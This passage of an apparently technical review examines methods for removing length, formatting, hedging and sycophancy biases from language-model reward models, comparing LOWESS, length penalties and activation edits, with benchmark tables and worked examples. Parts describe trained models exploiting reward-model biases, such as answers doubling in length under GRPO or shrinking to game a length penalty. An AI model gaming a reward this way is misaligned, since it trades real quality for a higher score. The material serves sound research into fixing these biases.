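| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3 / 61.0 / 60.6 | 58.6 / 54.6 / 51.3 | 8.07 / 8.16 / 7.96 |
| Gemma, GRM-2B | 58.8 / 61.5 / 59.9 | 57.2 / 50.0 / 55.6 | 8.01 / 7.84 / 7.87 |

LOWESS raised the length-controlled win rate in all four cases, but only by 1.2 to 5.3 points. The ordinary win rate fell in three cases, by as much as 7.2 points, and barely changed in the fourth. MT-Bench ratings also fell slightly in three cases. The length penalty produced a higher length-controlled win rate than LOWESS every time, the opposite of the earlier result, but it usually lowered the ordinary win rate more.

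Two combinations appear in both studies: Llama and Gemma, each with FsfairX labels. LOWESS gained 9.6 points for Llama in the first study and 5.3 in the second. For Gemma, it gained 6.7 and 5.3. The training settings differed, which may explain part of the gap. Gemma's answers after training on uncorrected labels were also shorter in the second study (1,931 characters on average, compared with 2,365 in the first), so the correction had less excess length to remove.

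The corrections changed the labels a great deal. With uncorrected FsfairX scores, the preferred response was the longer one in 63.2% of pairs. LOWESS reduced this to 41.7%, so the labels then favoured shorter responses. For GRM-2B, the share fell from 54.9% to 52.7% with LOWESS and to 25.7% with the length penalty, another case where a fixed rate was far too high for a particular reward model. Gemma trained on the LOWESS labels from FsfairX wrote MT-Bench answers averaging 1,289 characters, slightly shorter than the 1,323 before any DPO. Labels that favour shorter responses are not necessarily wrong, since those responses may be better, but Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the corrections penalised long responses too heavily. The RM-Bench reversal also suggests this.

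Human votes would be the most direct way to tell whether the trained models got better or worse, but neither training study collected them. The ordinary win rate is biased against the corrected labels because its judge favors long answers and the models now write shorter ones. The length-controlled win rate has the opposite weakness. If training on LOWESS-corrected labels leads a model to leave out a useful example, length control may treat the lost quality as an effect of length. LOWESS and length control can therefore agree with each other and both be wrong about what people want, as Hu and colleagues' comparison with human votes suggests.

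Zhao and colleagues found almost no benefit from a fixed length penalty in a smaller experiment, in which reward models relabelled 8,000 existing pairs for DPO. The length-controlled win rate fell from 58.56% to 57.67% for Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 57.35% to 57.78% for Gemma-2-9B. These figures are not comparable with those above, because the first study paired the best and worst of five fresh responses, whereas Zhao and colleagues used existing pairs and measured win rates against each model's own starting version. But the results suggest that the first study's large gains depend on its setup.

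### Scoring the steps of a mathematical solution

The clearest negative result concerns process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that these models have a length bias: scores rose when steps were lengthened by repeating or rewording them without changing the meaning. They then had three language models write 16 solutions to each problem and used a process reward model to select one, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table shows the percentage of selected solutions that were correct on two sets of mathematics problems.

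| Solutions from | Correction | MATH500 | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | None | 44.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | Length penalty | 44.8 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | Local average | 40.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | LOWESS | 39.0 | 69.6 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | None | 37.0 | 59.5 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Length penalty | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Local average | 33.2 | 56.3 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | LOWESS | 29.6 | 52.7 |
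| MuggleMath-13B | None | 30.4 | 59.1 |
| MuggleMath-13B | Length penalty | 30.0 | 59.3 |
| MuggleMath-13B | Local average | 27.4 | 55.3 |
| MuggleMath-13B | LOWESS | 23.5 | 50.7 |

LOWESS lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 8.4 points, and the local average lowered it by less. The length penalty made almost no difference. LOWESS also did not reliably shorten the selected solutions. On MATH500, those from Llama-3-70B and MuggleMath-13B became longer.

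Zheng and colleagues ran these corrections as baselines for their own method and may not have tuned them carefully, but the losses are too consistent to put down to chance. One likely cause, which they mention, is that very short steps often contain no valid reasoning, so length carries some information about correctness. The scores are also probabilities between 0 and 1, so a good step already close to 1 has less room for a length bonus than a doubtful one. The bonus therefore varies among steps of the same length, but the additive model requires it to be constant. The lowest-scoring step decides a solution's total, so one wrong correction can change which solution wins.

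## Removing the bias inside the network

The length penalty and LOWESS use only a response's score and length. Anyone who can run the reward model also has its activations, the numbers each layer computes to produce the score. Three recent methods change those activations while the model scores a response. They read the spurious feature from the network itself, so they can correct one response at a time, whereas LOWESS needs a batch.

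### Projecting out a direction

In most reward models, the last layer produces a vector h of several hundred or several thousand numbers, the hidden state, and a linear head turns it into the score:

r = w · h + constant

Fein and colleagues find and remove a direction in the space of hidden states that corresponds to the spurious feature. For length, they use correct solutions to school mathematics problems and a padded version of each. The method has four steps.

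1. Run the reward model on both versions and record h at the last token of each.
2. Subtract the average h of the concise solutions from the average h of the padded ones. Call the difference d.
3. Scale d to length 1, which gives the direction p = d / ‖d‖.
4. For any new response, replace h with h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p, and apply the head to h′.

p · h measures how far the hidden state extends along the direction. With α = 1, h′ has no component along that direction, and the operation is called null-space projection. To handle several features at once, Fein and colleagues first make the directions perpendicular so that the method doesn't remove the same component twice.

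Multiplying h′ by the head's weights shows what happens to the score:

w · h′ = w · h − α · (w · p) · (p · h)

The projection therefore subtracts a bias term, as the score-level corrections do, but the term depends on p · h instead of measured length. Its slope, w · p, comes from the reward model's head rather than from a curve fitted to scores. Suppose w · p is 0.5, and p · h is 4 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one. The full projection subtracts 2.0 from the padded answer's score and 0.5 from the concise answer's, so the padded answer's margin over the concise one shrinks by 1.5. If w · p is negative, the reward model penalises padding, and the same formula adds the penalty back to the score.

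Before the projection, padded solutions score w · d higher on average than concise ones. The projection reduces this average difference to exactly zero on those pairs, because d lies along p. The method therefore removes the whole average effect of the rewriting as bias, including any credit for a better explanation.

Both versions answer the same prompt, so anything in h that depends only on the prompt cancels in d. This avoids the confounding of prompt and length that affects a curve fitted to pooled scores.

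### Length, hedging and position

The table gives the results of Fein and colleagues' padding test before and after the projection. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise, before / after | Padded, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 / 45.8 | 83.7 / 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 / 78.9 | 67.5 / 75.9 |
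| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9 / 84.5 | 71.0 / 81.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 / 75.3 | 67.7 / 69.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 / 81.9 | 56.2 / 75.5 |

The method reduced bias both against and toward longer solutions. The AllenAI model had lost 25.0 points of accuracy when the correct solution was padded, and the projection reduced that loss to 6.4 points. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because the projection removed a preference for length that had inflated it. For the Skywork model built on Llama, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

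The length direction came from mathematics problems alone, but it also affected scores on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. DeBERTa's correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the four newer models, the correlation rose slightly, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 in the AllenAI model. An increase is the appropriate change for models that penalise padding, whereas LOWESS would have lowered the correlation.

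For hedging, each pair consisted of an answer that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the same answer stated directly. Before the projection, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 9.4 to 30.6 points, depending on the model. After the projection, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

A good reward model should still prefer direct wording when it can identify the correct answer, and hedged wording when it can't. Before the projection, the newer models nearly always preferred the direct version of a correct answer, including on most of the questions they got wrong. Afterwards, they still preferred it on questions they got right, but only about two times in three. On questions they got wrong, the hedged version scored higher more often in 18 of 20 combinations of model and data set (DeBERTa included). The projection removed a nearly uniform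 penalty on hedging, and the remaining preference depended on whether the model could answer the question.

In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues found that the full projection can overcorrect. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and checked which label received the highest score. They then correlated that label with whether the reward model had judged the question correctly. The full projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one built on Llama and from 0.27 to 0.10 for the AllenAI model. In the latter two models, the preference for confident labels had partly reflected whether the model judged correctly, and the projection weakened that link along with the bias. At half strength (α = 0.5), their correlations were 0.35 and 0.33. The best α differs between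 models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

The results for position were weaker. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. The AllenAI model's fell from 10.8 to 7.9, and the Skywork model built on Llama did not improve (7.6 before, 7.7 after). When the options appeared in running text instead, the Skywork model's accuracy gap between the first and last position shrank from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

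### What the projections cost

On RewardBench 2, the largest accuracy loss from any one projection was 2.3 points, for DeBERTa, which was already close to chance. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points from the length projection, and the three Skywork models each lost less than 1 point. Fein and colleagues report that the corrected models were statistically "non-inferior", but their test rules out only losses of more than 5 points. This margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

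The hedging projection changed the margins far more than the accuracy. In one Skywork model, it reduced the average margin between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2, but no Skywork model lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy. By the formula above, the subtracted term accounts for the difference of 15.0, so about three quarters of the original margin lay along a direction that was supposed to represent hedging.

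The direction evidently contains a lot of information about quality. The responses kept their order because the remaining quarter of the margin ranks them almost as well. For reinforcement learning, a developer would have to rescale the scores or adjust β to make up for the smaller margins.

### Sycophancy and model style

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position "low-complexity" biases. Removing one or a few directions can reduce these. Sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles are "high-complexity" biases, which are hard to reduce this way.

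The direction for sycophancy came from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion. Removing it made the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But the model also accepted fewer correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise get wrong (16.8%, down from 57.0%). On the mathematics questions, the AllenAI model accepted more wrong suggestions than before (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and far fewer correct ones (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

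Removing a direction for agreement reduces agreement with the user whether the user is right or wrong, because the direction is the same in both cases. Separating the two requires a direction in the hidden state that distinguishes agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. Fein and colleagues looked for one with a linear classifier and measured it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other. The classifier reached only 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, where guessing gives 0.5.

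The same test gave much higher values for length, 0.84 to 1.00 for distinguishing padded from concise solutions. After the researchers removed one direction and retrained the classifier, it reached only 0.51 to 0.77. The 0.77 came from the smallest Skywork model, which probably represents length along more than one direction.

The test does not support the two categories as clearly for the other biases. The AUC for position was only 0.64 in the Skywork model built on Llama, lower than any of the values for model style, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.85. Removing one direction reduced the style values to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as complete a reduction as for length. The case against a linear edit for style rests more on the argument that style is bound up with content and varies from prompt to prompt than on this test. The measured correlations do vary. All five reward models gave higher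 scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while several gave lower scores to text typical of the Llama-2 models. Fein and colleagues also cite Lamparth and colleagues, who warn that correcting for one feature can shift training pressure to correlated features.

An earlier study had more success with sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear classifier on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted its output S from the score:

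corrected score = r − λ · S

This method also reads a bias term from activations, but the penalty's weight, λ, is chosen, whereas projection takes its slope from the head. The weight was set so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original score among responses to the same prompt.

One test of the penalty used feedback about 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. In best-of-N selection with UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, increasing N made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original score but less with the corrected one.

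The two studies measured different things. A user's liking for a poem is no evidence of its quality, so removing agreement with the user lost nothing useful in that test. But a user who suggests an answer to a mathematics question may be right, and removing agreement can then discard useful information. Whether a linear correction for sycophancy succeeds therefore depends partly on whether the user's opinion is informative.

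### Editing the head instead

Because the head is linear, changing it once has the same effect as projecting every hidden state:

w′ = w − α · (w · p) · p

Liu and colleagues use this form in BiasReducer. It changes a weight vector, but the scores are the same as if it had changed the activations instead. They train a small encoder to recognise attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy in the hidden states. For each attribute, they compute the direction from the covariance between h and the encoder's output, instead of from a difference between two averages. They make the edit as strong as possible without losing more than a fixed amount of accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

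The BiasReducer paper's main objection to earlier edits is that someone has to decide in advance which bias to remove. For each new data set, BiasReducer ranks its stored edits by how strongly the scores vary with each edit's attribute and how much the edit would change the scores. This ranking needs no preference labels, but a person still has to write the list of attributes.

Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard split of RM-Bench, and by 18.0 points on a set of Chatbot Arena votes that favoured shorter answers. The bias always favours the wrong response in both tests, so a correction that reversed the bias instead of removing it would also improve these figures.

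### Fixing neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models), edits individual neurons throughout the network. It targets five features: length in characters, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt.

The method first runs each reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and records every neuron's activation after the last token. For each feature, such as length, it calculates the Spearman correlation between each neuron's activation and the feature's value, then selects the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest. When the model scores a new response, the method replaces the activations of these neurons with their medians over the 500 examples. If the feature is length, two responses of different lengths then have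 the same values in the selected neurons, so those neurons can't contribute to the margin. Setting the activations to zero worked less well.

The value of k can differ between features. With seven candidate values for each of the five features, there are 16,807 combinations, and an automated search tried 100 of them. The search selected 21,500 neurons for GRM-2B (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 for FsfairX (0.085%). Most of the neurons whose activations followed the features were in early layers.

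The table gives percentages before and after the edit. The last three rows show how often the preferred response in the DPO labels had more of the feature than the rejected one.

| Measure | FsfairX | GRM-2B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 86.68 / 86.80 | 88.96 / 89.13 |
| RM-Bench, Easy | 88.43 / 88.95 | 86.68 / 86.18 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 49.82 / 49.04 | 45.68 / 47.59 |
| Labels: longer response preferred | 63.19 / 63.35 | 54.85 / 51.71 |
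| Labels: more exclamation marks preferred | 51.95 / 53.02 | 67.61 / 61.90 |
| Labels: more bold type preferred | 67.13 / 68.27 | 65.25 / 64.97 |

The edit slightly reduced GRM-2B's preference for length and exclamation marks. In FsfairX, it barely changed any of the biases, and the gap between the Easy and Hard splits grew from 38.6 to 39.9 points. Shinoda and colleagues present the small changes in accuracy as an advantage because the method avoids the losses that the length penalty and LOWESS cause on pairs where the longer response is right, but a correction with almost no effect would also avoid those losses.

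DPO training on the edited labels gave better results. The length-controlled win rate rose in all four combinations of language model and reward model, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The ordinary win rate, which LOWESS and the length penalty usually lowered, rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points in three of them and fell by 0.6 in the fourth.

The gains for FsfairX are hard to attribute to debiasing, since its labels were as biased as before. Chance more likely explains some of them. For Llama-3-8B with FsfairX labels, the full edit raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%, but leaving out the exclamation-mark neurons, about 100 of the 1,900, lowered it to 37.1%. If so small a change in the edit can lower the win rate by 2.4 points, a gain of 1.7 points from a single training run is weak evidence that the edit helps.

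The modest effects may follow from how the method selects neurons. A neuron whose activation rises with length may affect the score by responding to something else that rises with length, such as the amount of information in the answer. Other neurons may contain the same information, so fixing a few thousand may not remove it from the network. The method also uses the same 500 examples to find the neurons and to choose how many to fix, and Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge a risk of overfitting.

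### Switching off sparse features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to separate them. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any token, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Because only a few features are active at a time, each tends to have a recognisable meaning.

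*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made autoencoders that expand each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 131,072 features. The autoencoders were trained on the original language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rather than on the reward models built on it. They reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well in layers 0 to 9 but badly in later layers, so *SteerRM* worked only in the first ten layers.

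To find the features that respond to formatting, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown, each with a plain version that had the same words but no markup. For every feature j, they calculated how much more active it was in the markdown version, averaged this difference over the pairs, and divided it by its spread:

score_j = μ_j / (σ_j + ε)

Here μ_j is the mean difference and σ_j its variation from pair to pair, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2 scores about 3, while one with μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.6 scores about 1.5. The score therefore favours features that respond to markdown reliably over features that respond strongly but only in some texts.

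SteerRM selects the ten features with the highest scores. When the reward model processes a response, SteerRM encodes the hidden states, sets these features to zero, decodes the result and passes it to the next layer. Most of the top candidate features were in layers 1 to 3, and many responded to visible marks such as the double asterisks around bold text.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench, in that order. The last column gives results for a simpler edit that Sun and colleagues tested for comparison.

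| Reward model | No edit | SteerRM | Mean difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (2024) | 88.9 / 74.9 / 47.3 | 83.9 / 74.1 / 56.5 | 20.8 / 54.0 / 81.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 / 73.4 / 47.5 | 81.1 / 71.2 / 54.9 | 46.8 / 46.4 / 49.6 |
| URM | 83.9 / 73.7 / 53.7 | 78.3 / 73.0 / 61.0 | 20.3 / 54.2 / 80.9 |
| AllenAI, base | 85.5 / 73.3 / 51.0 | 81.3 / 71.8 / 54.4 | 43.1 / 48.7 / 55.7 |
| AllenAI, instruct | 90.7 / 75.8 / 43.8 | 87.1 / 75.1 / 50.1 | 65.1 / 60.9 / 52.6 |
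| Tulu 3 | 91.9 / 73.8 / 33.9 | 86.4 / 73.6 / 44.2 | 53.9 / 48.6 / 44.4 |

SteerRM raised accuracy on the Hard split by 7.3 points on average, but lowered it by 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. It narrowed the average gap between Easy and Hard by about 30%, from 41.9 to 29.5 points. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from length, which the edit does not target.

The method depends on a good sample of pairs. With 50 pairs instead of 500, the Skywork model gained only 0.8 points on Hard and lost 8.1 on Easy. With 100 pairs, which Sun and colleagues regard as enough, the gain on Hard was 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 for 500 pairs.

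They also applied the ten features found in the Skywork model to the other five reward models. Accuracy on Hard rose in every case, which suggests that models built on the same language model share these features. The reward models differ in how much they rely on them. Tulu 3's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard, so its preference for rich style became a preference for plain style. Its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%.

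Two smaller tests covered a model not built on Llama and a bias other than markdown. On a reward model built on Gemma, the method raised Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8% and left Normal accuracy unchanged. In the second test, the researchers added polite phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs. This lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off features that responded to politeness raised it to 66.0%.

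### Why subtracting the mean difference failed

The simpler edit in the table uses the same 500 pairs without an autoencoder. At each layer, Sun and colleagues averaged the difference between the hidden states of the markdown and plain versions, and subtracted this vector d from the hidden state of every response:

h′ = h − d

Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper attributes the drop to entanglement, meaning that the mean difference contains information about quality as well as format, so subtracting it damages both. It concludes that an autoencoder is necessary.

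But Fein and colleagues also used a mean difference without an autoencoder, and their reward models kept most of their accuracy. Both studies edited the AllenAI reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The length projection lowered its RewardBench 2 score by 1.9 points, while the subtraction lowered its overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 10.6 points. The studies used different benchmarks and targeted different features, but two differences between the edits probably matter more.

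First, projection removes only as much of the direction as a response contains, whereas subtraction takes the same vector from every response, formatted or not. A plain response then moves as far from its normal position as a markdown one. In the last layer, this would have no effect on a margin at all:

w · (h₁ − d) − w · (h₂ − d) = w · h₁ − w · h₂

It does have an effect in earlier layers, because the later layers are nonlinear and receive hidden states unlike any they processed in training.

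Second, the subtractions can accumulate. Each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it received, so a difference that arises in layer 1 is usually still present in layer 9. The mean difference at each of those layers includes it, so subtracting all nine means removes it up to nine times. This would explain why the Skywork model and URM reversed their preference, with about 20% accuracy on Easy and 81% on Hard, rather than falling to chance on both. For the other models, especially QRM, the damage seems to have been more general.

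Entanglement may still be part of the problem, since Fein and colleagues' hedging direction clearly contained information about quality. Testing whether the autoencoder is necessary would require running a single projection on the same pairs and benchmark.

### What each method needs

All three methods require access to the reward model's internals, so none of them works when only its scores are available. Their other requirements differ.

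| | Null-space projection | CIRM | SteerRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it edits | Last hidden state, or the head | Neurons in many layers | Hidden states in layers 0 to 9 |
| Data for finding the feature | Contrasting pairs, usually about 500 per data set | 500 responses with measured features | 500 contrasting pairs |
| Preference labels | Only for tuning α | For choosing the number of neurons | Only for checking the result |
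| Other requirements | None | Search over settings | Autoencoder for the same base model |
| Assumed form of the feature | One or a few straight directions | Individual neurons that rise or fall with it | A few sparse features |

Projection requires the least computation, because a developer can build it into the head once and then score responses as usual. It also acts latest in the network, after the layers have combined format, length and content. SteerRM acts early, where a double asterisk is still a separate signal, but it passes hidden states through an autoencoder that reproduces them imperfectly. Reconstruction alone shifted the reward model's scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer.

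The choice of contrasting pairs matters as much as the edit. Deleting markdown from a text leaves its words intact, so a format direction or feature captures relatively little besides format. Length is harder to isolate. For their best-of-N test on AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues replaced the length direction from mathematics problems with one built from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt. If the longer responses are better on average, this direction will also capture some of the difference in quality.

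## Selection and training against a corrected score

Evaluation on a fixed data set measures how often the corrected score ranks two given responses correctly. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning instead favour the highest-scoring responses they can find, including those that score high only because the correction is wrong for them.

Selection amplifies a small leftover bias. Suppose the scores and lengths of the responses to one prompt are roughly normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The highest of 64 scores is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response is about 2.3 · ρ standard deviations longer than the average candidate. With two candidates, the factor is 0.56. If ρ is 0.1, best-of-2 adds 0.06 standard deviations of length and best-of-64 adds 0.23.

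### Pooled and within-prompt slopes

The relevant correlation here is among responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues fit one curve to the responses to all prompts, and its slope can be very different. For example, if two prompts have two responses each, a straight line fit to all four points can slope up even when the line through each prompt's two responses slopes down.

| Prompt | Length | Score | Score minus pooled slope × length | Score minus within-prompt slope × length |
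|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 2.99 | 2 |
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 3.98 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 3 | 2.89 | −8 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 4 | 3.88 | −8 |

Within each prompt, 100 extra characters raise the score by 1, a slope of 0.01 per character, while the pooled line has a slope of about 0.0001. Subtracting the pooled line lowers the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.10 to zero, but it only reduces the longer response's lead from 1 to 0.99, so best-of-2 still picks the longer response for both prompts. Subtracting the within-prompt slope instead produces a tie for each prompt, which is the correct result if the whole effect is bias. This also moves the two prompts' scores far apart, but that doesn't affect best-of-N, which never compares scores across prompts.

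For a straight line, the pooled slope is a weighted average:

pooled slope = w · (slope within prompts) + (1 − w) · (slope between prompt averages)

The weight w is the share of the total squared deviation in length that lies within prompts. In the example, w is about 1%, and the slope between prompt averages is zero because both prompts have an average score of 3.5. If prompts with longer responses also have higher average scores, as in the example of recipes and proofs, the pooled slope can be too steep. If they have lower average scores, the pooled slope can be negative, and the correction then adds a bonus for length.

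A local fit can avoid the problem when responses to different prompts fall in separate length ranges. With many responses to each of the two prompts, a window covering a third of the data would contain responses to only one prompt, and the local line would have the correct slope of 0.01. A window covering 90% of the data, the setting Huang and colleagues used on RewardBench, would also include many responses to the other prompt, which would flatten the line considerably.

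Even a very narrow window fails when different prompts have overlapping ranges of response length. Suppose each prompt has two responses, a shorter one that scores 3 and a longer one that scores 4. Their lengths are 100 and 200 characters for prompt 1, 200 and 300 for prompt 2, 300 and 400 for prompt 3, and so on. At 200 characters, the longer response to prompt 1 and the shorter response to prompt 2 average 3.5. The same is true at every length except the two ends, so the curve is flat and the correction removes almost none of the length effect. Real prompts overlap in this way, so a more flexible curve can't replace comparing responses to the same prompt.

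### Best-of-64 with five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested how much this matters for selection, using their 64 responses per AlpacaEval prompt from the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fitted the LOWESS curve and their own length projection on 293 prompts and applied both to the other 512. They did the same with GSM8K math questions, fitting on 512 and testing on 807. They then took each reward model's highest-scoring response to every test prompt.

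Each correlation in the table is between score and length within a prompt, averaged over prompts. The table lists correlations and accuracies in the order no correction, LOWESS, projection. It gives length-controlled win rates, in per cent, for LOWESS and then projection against the responses selected without a correction.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy, % |
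|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 / 0.048 / 0.005 | 50.43 / 54.42 | 0.297 / 0.015 / −0.005 | 32.8 / 32.3 / 36.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 / −0.099 / −0.011 | 48.65 / 46.23 | 0.030 / 0.146 / 0.001 | 71.5 / 67.9 / 71.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 / −0.065 / 0.087 | 50.07 / 51.48 | 0.022 / 0.112 / −0.007 | 68.3 / 68.3 / 68.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.065 / −0.138 / 0.032 | 48.24 / 51.69 | −0.005 / 0.134 / −0.008 | 71.9 / 71.3 / 71.9 |
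| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 / −0.228 / 0.041 | 51.19 / 51.76 | −0.024 / 0.074 / −0.013 | 65.8 / 66.2 / 65.7 |

On AlpacaEval, LOWESS raised the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.103 to 0.116, while the projection reduced it to 0.035. For the smallest Skywork model, LOWESS changed the correlation from 0.088 to −0.228. By the calculation above, best-of-64 would then choose responses about 0.5 standard deviations shorter than average, instead of about 0.2 longer.

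The formula for the pooled slope suggests why the errors have opposite signs on the two data sets. On AlpacaEval, prompts that call for long answers may also get higher scores, which makes the pooled curve too steep. On GSM8K, harder questions probably need longer solutions, which a small language model gets wrong more often. The pooled curve then falls with length, and subtracting it rewards longer solutions to the same question.

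Differences in the quality of the selected responses are less clear. The projection raised average GSM8K accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the gain came entirely from DeBERTa, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. LOWESS lowered the average to 61.2%, mainly because the AllenAI model lost 3.6 points. On AlpacaEval, the projection had the higher win rate for four of the five reward models, with an average of 51.1% against 49.7%.

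Fein and colleagues report that even a win rate of 50.43% is significantly above 50%. AlpacaEval's standard error is probably too small here, because it reflects the spread of the regression's predictions. With 512 independent verdicts, the error would be about 2 points, and only DeBERTa's 54.42% would stand out. The length-controlled win rate also adjusts for length across all prompts at once, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge, so GSM8K is the better test.

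The experiment is good evidence against using a pooled curve for best-of-N, but it does not show that the correction has to happen inside the network. With 64 candidates per prompt, one could estimate a length slope within each prompt from the scores alone, but Fein and colleagues did not compare against this method. Such a method would still treat any real advantage of longer responses to the same prompt as bias.

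### Drift during training

Best-of-N chooses among responses the language model already produces, whereas training changes what it writes. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 400 steps, using the Skywork-V2 reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The KL penalty (β = 0.001) was too weak to prevent this.

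The same reward model penalised padding in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, and its within-prompt correlation with length on AlpacaEval was only 0.134. Neither measurement would have led a developer to expect answers to double in length.

A bias curve fitted before such a run would have little data at the response lengths typical of the end of the run. Suppose the bias is 0.002 per character and the data stop at 6,000 characters. If the curve stays level beyond that point, a 7,000-character answer keeps an uncorrected bonus of 2.0, and training reinforces any answers that reach that range. If the curve instead continues at its last slope, the correction depends on the few longest responses in the original data.

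The curve can also become wrong at lengths it covered. It estimates the sum of the bias b(c) and the average quality m(c). The reward model's weights don't change, so b(c) stays the same if the additive model holds, but m(c) can change as training changes the responses. For example, long answers may be careful work at the start of training and padding later. If the additive model does not hold, the average bias can change too. If headings increase the bonus for length, for instance, the average bias will change as headings become more common.

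Refitting the curve on recent responses keeps it up to date. This takes little extra computation because training already requires scores for all the new responses, of which Li and colleagues' setup produces 1,024 per step (8 for each of 128 prompts).

The bigger drawback is that the reward keeps changing. The same response can earn different rewards at step 100 and step 200. Each refit also brings the average corrected score of the batch back to about zero, so a developer can no longer tell from the training reward whether the model is improving and needs a separate, fixed test. Refitting can also cancel real progress. If the language model learns to write long answers that are better than its short ones, the next refit will subtract their advantage as if it were bias. Refitting less often keeps the reward steadier but leaves the curve out of date for longer.

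These drawbacks follow from how the method works, but neither study of the LOWESS correction discussed here measured them. Huang and colleagues trained only with DPO, and Fein and colleagues did not train any language models.

### Length penalties in online training

GRPO already compares responses within prompts. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and computes an advantage for each:

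A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Any constant in a prompt's scores cancels. Length control in this setting usually adds a term to the reward instead of estimating a bias:

R̂ = R + λ · S

S depends on length, and λ sets its strength. In the DAPO method, S is zero up to a chosen length, then falls linearly to −1 at the length limit. For the Kimi k1.5 model, S ranges from 0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest, but is capped at zero for wrong answers. Many of these penalties come from training on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer and the reward is 0 or 1.

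Li and colleagues show what is wrong with simple addition. The numerator of the advantage becomes

(R − mean of R) + λ · (S − mean of S)

If all responses in a group have nearly the same reward, the first part almost disappears and length determines which ones the model learns from. The model can then raise its reward by writing shorter answers, whether or not they are good. In the experiment, answers quickly became shorter and the task reward suffered at every value of λ tested.

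The same objection applies to a correction that subtracts too much. Length no longer affects the reward if the estimated bias curve is exactly right, but if the curve is too steep, the excess acts as an additive penalty, which the language model can avoid by writing shorter answers.

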